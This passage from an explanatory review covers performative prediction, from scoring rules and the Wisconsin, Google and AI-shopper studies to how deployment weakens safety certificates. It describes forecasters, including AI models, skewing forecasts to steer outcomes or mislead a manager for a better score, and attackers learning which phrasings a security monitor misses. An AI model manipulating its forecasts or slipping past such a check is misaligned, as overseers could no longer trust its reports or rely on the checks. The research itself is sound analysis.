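The honest forecast has a loss of 0.24, all from the second term. If the forecaster instead gives a bank run a 100% chance, the true probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

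The same thing happens when the forecast has much less influence on the outcome. Moving the forecast away from the honest one by a small amount h adds an error proportional to h², but changes the outcome's variance, R(1 − R), by an amount proportional to h. The second effect is larger when h is small enough, so moving in the right direction improves the score unless R is exactly 1/2 or doesn't respond to the forecast.

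*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. For any sufficiently smooth, strictly proper rule, and under mild conditions on how people react, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at the extremes. With squared error and two outcomes, that forecast is off by at most the slope of R times the forecast's distance from 1/2. In the bank example, this limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.2.

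If there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, some scoring rule makes the error as small as desired. But the penalties become very uneven. If the slope is at most 0.5 and the tolerance τ is 0.01, the rule used in the proof penalizes a small error near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as the same error near 1/2. Halving the tolerance raises that factor to about 130,000. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

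#### Recovering honest forecasts

One solution is to stop rewarding the system for influencing outcomes. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is always honest, and retraining can find such a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no-regret learning also leads to nearly honest forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

However, honesty doesn't determine which outcome occurs. In another of their bank examples, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Retraining leads to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so the score gives no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank probably survives under that forecast.

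Another solution is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 as an example. If a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, there may be no single forecast that comes true. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" can be correct whatever the government decides.

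Conditional forecasts give forecasters a new way to manipulate the decision. Suppose action A succeeds half the time, action B succeeds a quarter of the time, and a manager chooses the action with the better forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25, because the manager chooses A. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the manager chooses B, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast goes undetected because the manager never tries A.

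Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies. The manager can pay the forecaster mainly for how well the chosen action turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy, but this requires the manager to put a value on every outcome. Or the manager can collect several outcomes, estimate how much of the forecaster's error comes from unavoidable randomness, and subtract that amount. For the coin, this would leave only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, so making the coin more lopsided would no longer improve the forecaster's score.

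Hudson makes two forecasters compete, rewarding each with its own score minus the other's. Persuading the manager to take an easier-to-predict action then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains. If both know the true probabilities and the manager believes the more favorable forecast for each action, the manager always chooses the best action in equilibrium. In a toy experiment, this kind of competition removed manipulation that models had already learned, and did so faster than removing the incentive to manipulate.

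### When steering is the purpose

Some predictions are useful only if they change the outcome. Krueger and his co-authors give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. The system works well if the collisions it predicts don't happen. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the school districts also intend their graduation forecasts to change the outcome.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* contrasts two hospital models. One flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, so that staff can prevent the readmission. The other predicts death and may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Both models change the outcomes they predict, so the amount of influence a model has, sometimes called performative power, doesn't show whether it does good. The review also describes a dispute over whether to welcome this influence or correct for it. Welcoming it may let people's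 values shape forecasts until nobody trusts the forecasts, but correcting for it may lose its benefits.

A school can avoid part of this conflict by separating the forecast from the goal. It can ask for conditional forecasts, such as a 40% chance of dropping out without tutoring and 25% with it, and choose the option that keeps more students in school. Both forecasts can be correct whatever the school decides, as long as they affect students only through the tutoring. To check them, though, the school has to compare similar students with and without tutoring, so some students who might have benefited won't get it.

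## How large are these effects in real deployments, and how are they measured?

Few researchers have measured how people react to a deployed model. In most of the experiments described so far, the reaction follows a formula the researchers chose, and the work on harmful self-fulfilling predictions in medicine reports no measured harm. The Kenyan phone experiment did measure people's reactions, although its researchers paid them to respond.

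Real data are scarce partly because a single deployment shows only one point of the distribution map, which describes how the data depend on the model. To learn the map, an institution has to compare several models and know what each one predicted for whom. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performative Learning Theory* that historical records of these predictions are usually unavailable. Simulations avoid the problem because their designers write the map themselves. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, anyone who knows the map well enough to simulate it can train a nearly optimal model without deploying anything.

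### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Each year from 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicted how likely students in grades 5 to 8 were to finish high school on time, and labelled their risk of dropping out as low, moderate or high. The state wanted schools to help high-risk students first, so a warning that led to effective help would make its own prediction less accurate.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The system sorted students well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group. But these figures don't show whether the labels changed students' outcomes.

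To find out, the researchers used the system's cutoffs. A student got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%. Students with predictions of 75.4% and 75.6% are nearly identical apart from their labels, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval | Students near the cutoff |
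|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

An effect of 4.8 percentage points would be substantial, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the confidence interval includes zero (p = 0.17), and Perdomo and colleagues say they can't rule out that the label had no effect. If the estimate stayed the same, they would need about twice as many students near the cutoff to exclude zero. Rodemann and colleagues list school warning systems among the predictions that change outcomes, but the Wisconsin data don't establish that these systems do.

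The result is also hard to interpret because nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the warnings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A weak effect could mean that the help didn't work or that students never got it. Randomized trials elsewhere don't settle the matter. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students, a warning system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades.

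Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have greatly exaggerated the Wisconsin system's influence. Students graduated much more often than it predicted, as they would if the warnings had led to effective help. For example, White students given about a 35% chance of graduating did so 80% of the time, as did non-White students given about a 60% chance. To explain these gaps, help would have had to raise graduation rates by tens of percentage points, far more than the estimates at the cutoffs suggest, so most of the error must have come from something else.

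The feedback was also slow, with a model's effect on its students taking about five years to reach the training data. The state had to wait for students to graduate, so the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. At that speed, even a few rounds of retraining would take decades.

### The power to redirect clicks

A search engine gets feedback much faster, because users click within seconds of seeing the results. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival price-comparison services down its search results and displaying its own service prominently. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. A central question in the case was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down.

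*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how the order of search results affects clicks, without Google's cooperation. Its browser extension randomly rearranged the results each time a participant searched, adding a delay of about 40 milliseconds, too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants produced about 57,000 clicks, almost all on Google.

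Moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Advertisements and shopping boxes took away further clicks, as this table shows for searches where Google would normally display a shopping box.

| Change to the page | Share of the top result's clicks lost |
|---|---|
| Add the shopping box | 23% |
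| Add advertisements and the box | 44% |
| Add the box and move the result down one place | 53% |
| Add both and move the result down one place | 66% |

The researchers used these numbers to estimate Google's performative power, which is the most that a platform can change people's outcomes by changing its algorithm. Let a₀ be what the platform does now, A the set of things it could do instead, and z(q) the outcome of search q. Then performative power is

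P = max over a in A of the average over q of E|z(q) under a₀ − z(q) under a|.

Here z is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google ranks first and 0 otherwise. In the experiment, moving that result down two places changed the average of z by 0.27, so P is at least 0.27. The true value could be higher, because the researchers tried only a few mild rearrangements and because changes in opposite directions on different searches can cancel out in an average.

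The experiment also gives a real example of the difference between a stable model and a good one. Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so ranking results by clicks would have tended to preserve any of the orders tested. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. Yet Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it there, which suggests that Google's order reflects relevance better. A company that used only one order couldn't make this comparison.

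The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the sample may not represent all users. However, the Commission had found a similar loss for a two-place move in British data. The researchers also assume that rearranging one search doesn't affect how a person behaves in later ones. This is plausible for small changes that users don't notice, but after a lasting drop in quality, people might learn to scroll further or switch to another search engine. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because the rearrangements made the results noticeably worse.

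### Sellers who adapt to AI shoppers

When an AI agent shops for someone, sellers have a reason to write for the agent instead of the person. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how much a seller could gain this way. They built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time and asked each of three AI models to choose one. Then they gave another AI the sales figures and had it rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. They ran the same 200 trials before and after the change.

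| AI shopper | Average gain in market share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | 1.4 |

These averages come from very uneven results. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product and shopper, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, the product gained between 9 and 24 percentage points of market share. Only one seller rewrote its description in each test. If all eight did, they couldn't all gain, because market shares add up to 100%.

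An update also changed one of the shoppers, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row. This redistributed sales even though the products stayed the same. Sellers who had adapted to the old version would have had to adapt again. All three models now have more capable successors, so the exact figures are out of date.

The mock shop shows what sellers could gain by adapting, but not whether real sellers do. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) looked for such adaptation in over six million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then trained two smaller models to predict its decision, one with the listing's text and one without. If the model without the text gives the actual decision a 50% chance and the model with the text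 gives it 80%, the listing provides log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits, of usable information.

Listings created after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 contained an average of 0.143 bits more than earlier ones, over 40% of the largest possible increase. The effect weakened over the following year and grew again in late 2024, when ChatGPT became able to browse live listings. It didn't appear in a comparison with legally regulated text or in categories such as art, where buyers are sensitive to the use of AI. A separate study found little or no change in how useful the listings were to human readers.

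More usable information means that the AI's decision is easier to predict from the listing, not that the AI is more likely to choose the product. But listings with more usable information also had more reviews, a rough sign of sales, and this link appeared only after ChatGPT's release. The data are observational, so they can't show that AI shoppers caused the change. Frey and Ethayarajh allow for several explanations, including deliberate optimization and sellers copying successful competitors. They ruled out one other, that the change came from sellers using AI to write their listings.

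A simulation can isolate how sellers react to AI assistants by preventing some sellers from reacting. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026), six simulated car-rental companies charge less than their costs and make up the difference with fees hidden in a twenty-clause contract. Half of the renters have an AI assistant that reads the contract. The simulation compares companies that can change their terms with companies whose terms are fixed. For example, if assistants cost the companies with fixed terms $100 in fees, and the other companies earn $40 more than they do, the companies that can change their terms have recovered 40% of the loss.

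### Was it the model or something else?

Outside the laboratory, nobody can hold the sellers' behavior fixed, and the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of a hospital whose patients are getting older while its triage model affects when they arrive. Both trends alter the data, but withdrawing the model would stop only the change in arrival times.

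Randomized deployment separates the model's effect from other changes by using different models at the same time. Suppose the forecaster in the coin example deploys θ = 0 for a random half of the tosses and θ = 0.2 for the rest. The coin's tilt is 0.2 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. Dividing the 0.05 difference in tilt by the 0.2 difference in θ gives the correct feedback strength, 0.25. If something else raises the tilt by 0.03 in both halves, the difference in tilt is still 0.05.

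#### When people affect each other

A randomized trial fails if the model used for one person affects another. Suppose 2,000 drivers are leaving a concert. The main road takes 30 minutes, and the country road takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for each car on it. A navigation service tests its advice on 100 randomly chosen drivers and sends them all along the country road. They get home in 12 minutes, so the trial shows a saving of 18 minutes. If the service then gives everyone the same advice, the country road takes 50 minutes, which is 20 minutes longer than the main road.

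Statisticians call this problem interference. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner require that there be no interference when they use a randomized experiment to put a lower limit on performative power. The Wisconsin comparison may have the same weakness. If a school has a fixed number of tutoring hours, a student who gets help because of a high-risk label may take it from a student just above the cutoff. The comparison would then count both the first student's gain and the second student's loss as benefits of the label.

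Interference can also hide a reaction completely. The simulated rental companies don't know which renters have an assistant, so they offer everyone the same new terms. Comparing renters with and without an assistant would measure the assistant's effect under those terms, but not how the terms changed because assistants exist. The same would be true of Etsy, where people and AI agents read the same listings.

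One remedy is to randomize whole groups that have little contact with each other, for example cities instead of individual drivers. This captures the traffic jam, but a country has far fewer cities than drivers, so the estimate is less precise. It also wouldn't help with sellers who serve the whole country.

#### Estimating feedback from two retrainings

An institution that can't randomize may still estimate the feedback from its past models. Hardt shows that two successive retrainings are enough if the outcome is a fixed signal plus a fixed multiple of the prediction. In the coin example, retraining produces the models 0, 0.2 and 0.25. The feedback strength is the ratio of the second change to the first, 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The forecaster can then calculate the stable model as 0.2/(1 − 0.25) = 0.267 without retraining again.

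If training includes a penalty λ on large predictions, the ratio must be multiplied by 1 + λ to give the feedback. In the earlier video example, λ was 6 and the predictions for a video of quality 1 were 0, 0.143 and 0.204. The second change is about 0.43 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 7 gives 3, the correct feedback. If some kinds of video respond more strongly than others, the same calculation works for each kind separately.

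The estimate is biased if the outcome also drifts for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the coin's own tilt rises from 0.2 to 0.23 between the two retrainings. The models are then 0, 0.2 and 0.28, which gives a ratio of 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. The forecaster would attribute the whole change to the model and overestimate the feedback by 60%. Hardt proves that the ratio no longer identifies the feedback when the signal or the feedback changes over time, unless the institution knows something about how they change.

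The formula also assumes unlimited data. With 1,000 tosses per round, the estimated feedback has a standard error of about 0.10, so a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.45. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 100,000 tosses per round.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Ordinary confidence intervals account only for chance variation in the latest sample. When a model shapes its own data, earlier errors matter too. If an unlucky sample makes a bank's credit score slightly wrong, customers react to the wrong score, and the next model learns from their reaction. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, split each model's error into two parts to account for this:

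error of the new model = chance error in the latest sample + error inherited from the previous model.

For the coin, retraining passes on 25% of the previous error. If each sample adds a variance of v, the total variance settles at v/(1 − 0.25²), or about 1.07v, so ignoring the variance inherited from earlier rounds does little harm. With a feedback strength of 0.9, the total is v/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3v. A 95% interval that ignored the inherited variance would then be less than half as wide as it should be, and would contain the stable model only about 61% of the time, even after many rounds of retraining.

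To calculate the inherited part, the institution must know how a small change in the model affects the data. Gao and colleagues estimate this by deploying slightly altered models and measuring how the data distribution shifts. They prove that the resulting confidence regions are accurate when each round has enough data, even in early rounds when the model is still changing, so the method suits a government that can change a policy only a few times.

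One study tested its method on synthetic data, on a simulation based on a real educational study, and on a router, a program that decides which language model should answer each question. The router's choices determine which answers it is trained on, so its mistakes affect its later training data. In these tests, standard confidence regions often did not contain the stable model.

The method assumes that the distribution changes smoothly with the model, so it doesn't cover populations that change abruptly at a cutoff. It also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. It therefore measures uncertainty about a feedback loop, but it can't separate changes caused by the loop from changes caused by outside factors.

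### Changing people and learning about them

Institutions often test a model on some people before using it on everyone. A navigation company might try a new model in San Francisco and then release it to the whole Bay Area. Rodemann and colleagues ask how well the results of such a trial apply to the full population when people in the trial react to the predictions and everyone else may react later.

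There are proven upper limits on the difference between a model's loss in a trial and its loss in the wider population. The limits have one part that shrinks as the trial grows and another that depends on the share of participants whose data changed in response to the model. A larger trial doesn't reduce the second part if the same share react. In the worst case for a trial in San Francisco, drivers there follow the predictions and make them come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

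Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German employment records. Job centers may use a predicted risk of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and training that works makes the prediction wrong. The study covered 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, and the records of 1,816 of them (about 3%) changed within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the loss of a model retrained on the changed data would be at most 0.30 higher in the population than in the sample. Only 0.01 of that limit comes from chance variation, and the rest comes from the reaction of the 3%.

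This is a weak guarantee, because a model that gives everyone a 50% chance has a loss of only 0.69 on the same scale. The researchers also present the data as an illustration, not a measurement. The records contain no predictions, so some of the 1,816 people may have changed for reasons unrelated to any model.

In a second example, Rodemann and colleagues simulated a policy that gives training to between 1% and 50% of 41,585 job seekers, starting with those at highest risk, and assumed that everyone who got training found a job. The guarantee became weaker as the policy helped more people. They describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it.

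They recommend using the first model, which learned from data that no prediction had influenced, and using the later data only to estimate how many people will react. For example, if 3.0% of 60,147 randomly chosen people react, the agency can be 95% confident that less than about 3.1% of the population would. This calculation assumes that people react independently, so it wouldn't work for drivers who get in each other's way.

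The recommendation gives the strongest guarantee, but not necessarily the best model. In the coin example, the first model, θ = 0.2, has a performative risk of 0.190. Retraining once gives θ = 0.25 and lowers the risk to 0.181. But the limits must also hold for populations that react in the most damaging way, and for those populations, retraining on a sample that has already reacted can do harm.

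## What does a safety certificate promise once deployment changes the environment?

A trial on people who haven't adapted to a model may not show how the model will perform once they have. Engineers face the same problem when they certify a robot or a software agent before deploying it. A safety certificate has four parts: the agent's policy, a model of its environment, a safety condition, and a proof that the policy meets the condition in that model. Deployment can change the environment so that the model no longer describes it accurately, even though the proof remains valid for that model.

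Guaranteed safe AI, an approach researchers set out in 2024, calls for a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model could in principle include people's reactions to the system, but someone would have to know those reactions before anyone had seen the system in use.

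### A safety filter for a learning robot

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that sits between a learning algorithm and the machine it controls. At each step the algorithm proposes an action, and the filter lets it through if the machine could still reach a known safe state afterwards. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that keeps a safe state within reach. When it can't find a new path to a safe state, it follows the last one it found.

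The safety condition is that, with at least a chosen probability, the machine never leaves its permitted states. The environment model predicts the next state and sets a limit on how wrong that prediction can be. To allow for errors, the filter plans within limits that get tighter the further ahead it looks. In a simulation, an algorithm learned to swing a pendulum from 0 degrees (hanging down) to 180 without passing 185. With the settings used, plans had to stay below about 181 degrees one step ahead and below about 118 degrees 19 steps ahead. The pendulum was upright after eight attempts and never passed 185 degrees, but the same algorithm broke that limit when it ran without the filter.

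The guarantee covers any learning algorithm, because the filter can override every action. This works for a pendulum, which obeys the same physics whatever policy drives it. It can also work for some human reactions. If a worker steps aside when a robot comes close, engineers can include that in the prediction of the next state. But a worker who has learned over several weeks that the robot always stops may respond differently to a robot in the same position. The prediction error may then exceed its assumed limit, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

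### Certificates for software agents

More recent work on certifying general-purpose agents also relies on premises about the environment. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent understands its whole environment, so they certify its knowledge one transition at a time. A transition might be submitting a checkout form, a single step on which the whole task depends.

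In their test, the agent chooses between two goals, exactly r successes in n attempts at the step or exactly r + 1. An agent that expects the step to succeed often will prefer the larger number until r is high, so the value of r at which it switches reveals the probability it assigns to success. With 49 attempts and an agent that falls at most 1% short of the best possible performance on these goals, the estimate for a step that succeeds 90% of the time is off by at most about 1.1 percentage points.

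Lu and colleagues assume that the true probability is fixed, and their algorithm takes it as an input. Suppose a shop responds to many AI customers by adding a check for bots, and the agent's success rate drops from 90% to 40%. The certificate would still correctly describe how well the agent understood the shop before it added the check.

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper limit on the probability that an agent's next action breaks a security policy, and block the action if the limit is too high. For example, an agent may be about to send text based on two messages to an outside service, when one message has a 45% chance of containing a secret and the other has a 25% chance. A monitor that checks each message against a 50% threshold would allow the action. But the chance that at least one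 message contains a secret could be as high as 70%, because the two risks may not be independent.

The limit depends on how often tools such as redaction software fail, which engineers estimate from past trials. If a tool never failed in 3,000 independent trials, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't influence this rate, and leave others to test that assumption. If people who write to the agent learn which phrasings the software misses, the rate will rise even though the proof is correct.

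Some certificates include a check that their assumptions hold. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a care-home robot that must visit three rooms before 15:00. Before the robot moves, one layer of software compares its plan with the instructions and rules, and another checks that the robot is certified for current conditions. A third layer controls its movements. Each layer's guarantee provides the assumption the next layer needs. If each guarantee has a 99.9% chance of holding when the previous ones do, all three have a 99.7% chance of holding together.

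When the robot leaves the conditions it was certified for, the guarantees that depend on those conditions no longer hold. Its sensors can detect a dark corridor or a restricted room, but they may not detect that residents have learned to step in front of it. Bensalem and colleagues list changes during deployment and interactions among several agents as open problems.

### How quickly the guarantee weakens

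If the environment changes only slightly, part of the guarantee still holds. Suppose a certificate limits the chance of a violation over T steps to p. After deployment, people react, and each step's transition probabilities shift by at most δ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If workers used to step in front of a robot 1% of the time in a certain situation, they now do so at most 1% + δ of the time.

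The weaker guarantee comes from a coupling argument, which compares two random processes by running them side by side and making them agree as often as possible. Here the two processes are the same policy run in the old and new environments from the same starting state.

1. As long as both runs have had the same history, their next states can agree with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The runs therefore stay identical for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵀ. The chance that they ever separate is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ, which is no more than Tδ.
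3. A violation in the new environment requires either that the runs separate or that the same violation happens in the old environment, which has a probability of at most p.

So the chance of a violation in the new environment is at most

p + 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ p + Tδ.

*On the effect of perturbation of conditional probabilities in total variation* (2013) proves the two underlying inequalities for general random processes. With p = 0.001, T = 1,000 and δ = 0.0001, the simpler bound rises from 0.1% to 10.1%, and the sharper bound rises to 9.6%.

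A real environment can come very close to this bound. Suppose each step originally had about a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, which gives 0.1% over 1,000 steps. If people's reactions add a one-in-10,000 chance to each step, the chance over 1,000 steps rises to 9.6%. Many changes do less harm, and some make the agent safer, for example if workers learn to keep away from it. But the certificate contains no information about the new environment, so it can't be used to tell which of these cases applies.

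To keep the simpler bound below 0.2%, δ must be less than one in a million. Even for a single dangerous event in a single situation, engineers would need about three million independent observations without the event to be 95% confident that its probability is below one in a million, and they would have to collect those observations in the environment after deployment. The bound also grows with operating time. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift, and at δ = 0.0001 the bound for the whole shift is above 100%.

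A model's average accuracy is also the wrong thing to check, because δ must cover every situation the policy can lead to. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The chosen policy may therefore often lead to situations where the model is most wrong.

### Safe, stable and optimal are different

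The main theorems of performative prediction concern losses and rewards, not safety limits, so applying them to certificates is an inference. Much of it follows from the definitions. Let V(π, M) be the chance of a violation when policy π runs in environment M. If M₀ is the environment before deployment and M(π) is the one that π induces, then the certificate proves V(π, M₀) ≤ p, while safety requires

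V(π, M(π)) ≤ p.

Stability and optimality compare policies only by their reward, so a stable or optimal policy needn't be safe.

Suppose the warehouse that allows one near miss a day can run its robot slowly or fast. A slow robot doesn't change how people walk. A fast one makes more trips and blocks the aisles more often, so workers start to squeeze past it.

| Policy | Deliveries per hour | Daily near misses, old walking habits | Daily near misses, new walking habits |
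|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 20 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 30 | 0.8 | 2 |

Both policies pass a safety test based on workers' old habits. If the reward is the number of deliveries, the fast policy is stable and optimal, and the slow policy is neither. But once workers adapt to the policy in use, the fast one causes two near misses a day, while the slow one is safe.

#### Certificates during retraining

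If the warehouse retrains under the safety limit, it never settles on a policy. It first deploys the fast policy, which passes at 0.8 near misses. Workers then change their habits, and on the new data the fast policy fails, so the warehouse switches to the slow one. Workers return to their old habits, the fast policy passes again, and the warehouse switches back. Each certificate is correct for the environment just before deployment, but the fast policy breaks the limit every time the warehouse deploys it.

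The same gap exists whenever retraining converges gradually. Chen and Huang point out that retraining treats the current policy's environment as fixed, so a certificate issued during retraining would seem to always cover the previous policy's environment rather than the one the new policy creates. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, make this point about self-driving cars. Data on pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car don't show what they will do when the car accelerates.

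If retraining converges, the gap shrinks, so the early deployments are probably the riskiest. Suppose the first deployment shifts the transition probabilities by 0.0001 per step, each later one shifts them half as much as the one before, and engineers issue a new 0.1% certificate each time. Over 1,000 steps, the bounds for the first four policies are 10.1%, 5.1%, 2.6% and 1.35%, and the bound first falls below 0.2% with the eighth policy. Searching for an optimal policy would presumably be harder to certify, because Chen and Huang's method deploys many slightly altered policies during the search.

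Engineers can also certify a whole region of policies in advance, as *SafeAdapt* (2026) does, but its certificate applies only within the distribution of the data used to demonstrate the task.

#### Safe on average

The guarantee for Farina and Perdomo's stable mixtures holds only on average. By analogy, a mixture of policies could meet a safety limit on average even if some of the policies break it. If the warehouse chose the fast policy at random on 40% of days, and workers adapted immediately each day, it would average 0.92 near misses a day. That average is within the limit, but every day under the fast policy would have two near misses.

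For acting agents, even the average guarantee is weaker. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that learners can find a locally stable mixture of policies even when a policy can change the transition probabilities in any way. A mixture is locally stable if no alternative looks better when its advantage in each state is weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state. The paper also constructs an environment in which, for every mixture, some other policy would do substantially better. An alternative can look poor or irrelevant in the local comparison because its benefits lie in states that the deployed policies rarely reach. These states matter even more for safety, since serious accidents tend to begin there.

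The paper also assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the learner draws in each episode. Workers change their habits slowly, so they would probably respond to the mixture as a whole, which could make the fast days more or less dangerous than the table suggests.

#### Low sensitivity is a claim about people

All these problems would be minor if the sensitivity ε were small, meaning that people hardly reacted to deployment, but whether it is small is an empirical question. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* notes that such assumptions are hard to verify and may fail when other agents adapt, because their best responses can change abruptly.

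Even a correct measurement of ε might not be enough to keep a certificate valid. Sensitivity limits the earth mover's distance, which measures how far outcomes move on average, but the coupling argument requires a limit on total variation. Suppose a worker now has a one-in-10,000 chance of stepping two metres into the robot's path. The earth mover's distance is only 0.0002 metres, but the total variation is 0.0001, which was enough to raise the bound from 0.1% to 10.1%. Total variation can also be large when a change is almost harmless. If a worker who always walked exactly 2 metres from the robot now always walks 1.99 metres from it, the earth mover's distance is 0.01 metres, but the total variation is 1, the largest possible value.

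### Certifying against every reaction

Engineers can avoid predicting people's reactions by proving that the policy is safe for any behaviour within set limits. *Safe Interactions via Monte Carlo Linear-Quadratic Games* (2025) models a person as an opponent who tries to make the robot perform as badly as possible, within limits that the designer sets. If the robot is safe against this opponent, it is safe against any other behaviour within those limits, including behaviour that people learn after deployment.

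This argument is sound, but the resulting robot may be too cautious to be useful. Suppose a robot needs one second to stop and must stay at least a metre from people while it moves. If people can walk at two metres per second in any direction, the robot must start braking whenever someone comes within three metres, even ignoring the distance it covers while braking. In an aisle three metres wide, it could never pass anyone. Some conditions are impossible to guarantee, such as staying a metre from everyone at all times, because a worker can walk up to the robot after it stops.

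*Safety with Agency* (2025) notes that protecting against worst-case human decisions can make robots overly conservative, and describes two ways to reduce the problem. A robot can plan its route to avoid situations in which its safety filter would have to intervene, or it can adjust the conditions under which the filter operates as its predictions of what a person will do become more certain. The first method keeps the worst-case guarantee, but the second may weaken it if those predictions rely on habits that the robot's presence will change. Similarly, a designer's assumed top walking speed will still hold after deployment if it is based on human anatomy, but may not if it is based on how fast workers have walked so far.

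### Modelling the reaction as a game

A less cautious approach uses people's goals to predict how they will respond to the policy, as the Stackelberg approach does in strategic classification. The certificate then covers that response, but it depends on assumptions about those goals.

Suppose a worker can save 10 seconds by cutting in front of a robot, and considers a collision as bad as losing 1,000 seconds. Cutting across is worthwhile only if the chance of a collision is below 1%. If the robot fails to stop 2% of the time, the worker waits and there are no collisions. Engineers then improve the brakes so that they fail only 0.1% of the time. The worker now cuts across, and 500 crossings a day cause a collision every other day on average. A game-theoretic model would have predicted these collisions because it includes the worker's response to the better brakes, which a certificate based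 on the old behaviour leaves out.

But if the worker considered a collision as bad as losing 20,000 seconds, the better brakes would cause no collisions. The certificate therefore depends on how much time a worker would give up to avoid a collision, which is hard to measure and differs between people. The model in the Kenyan phone experiment greatly overpredicted gaming of the standard rule, even though it used carefully estimated costs.

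Treating the person as a pure opponent removes the need to know their motives, but brings back the excessive caution. The result also depends on who moves first. If a robot commits to passing on the left, an opponent who knows this can block that side, but if the opponent must choose a side first, the robot can always get past. A certificate should normally assume that the robot commits first, because people can watch a deployed policy for weeks and learn what it will do.

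In complex tasks, engineers can't compute the worst opponent exactly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains a robot's emergency policy against a learned adversary, in a game where the robot has 62 observations and 12 controls. Such training can make a robot much safer, but it doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because the method converges to a local solution and the robot may still be vulnerable to an attack the adversary never discovered.

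### Monitoring and withdrawing the agent

If nobody can predict the reaction, the operator can deploy the agent, watch for changes and withdraw it if the certificate's assumptions fail. This works well when mistakes do little harm or when harmless warning signs appear first. In the warehouse, workers might start walking closer to the robot long before anyone gets hurt.

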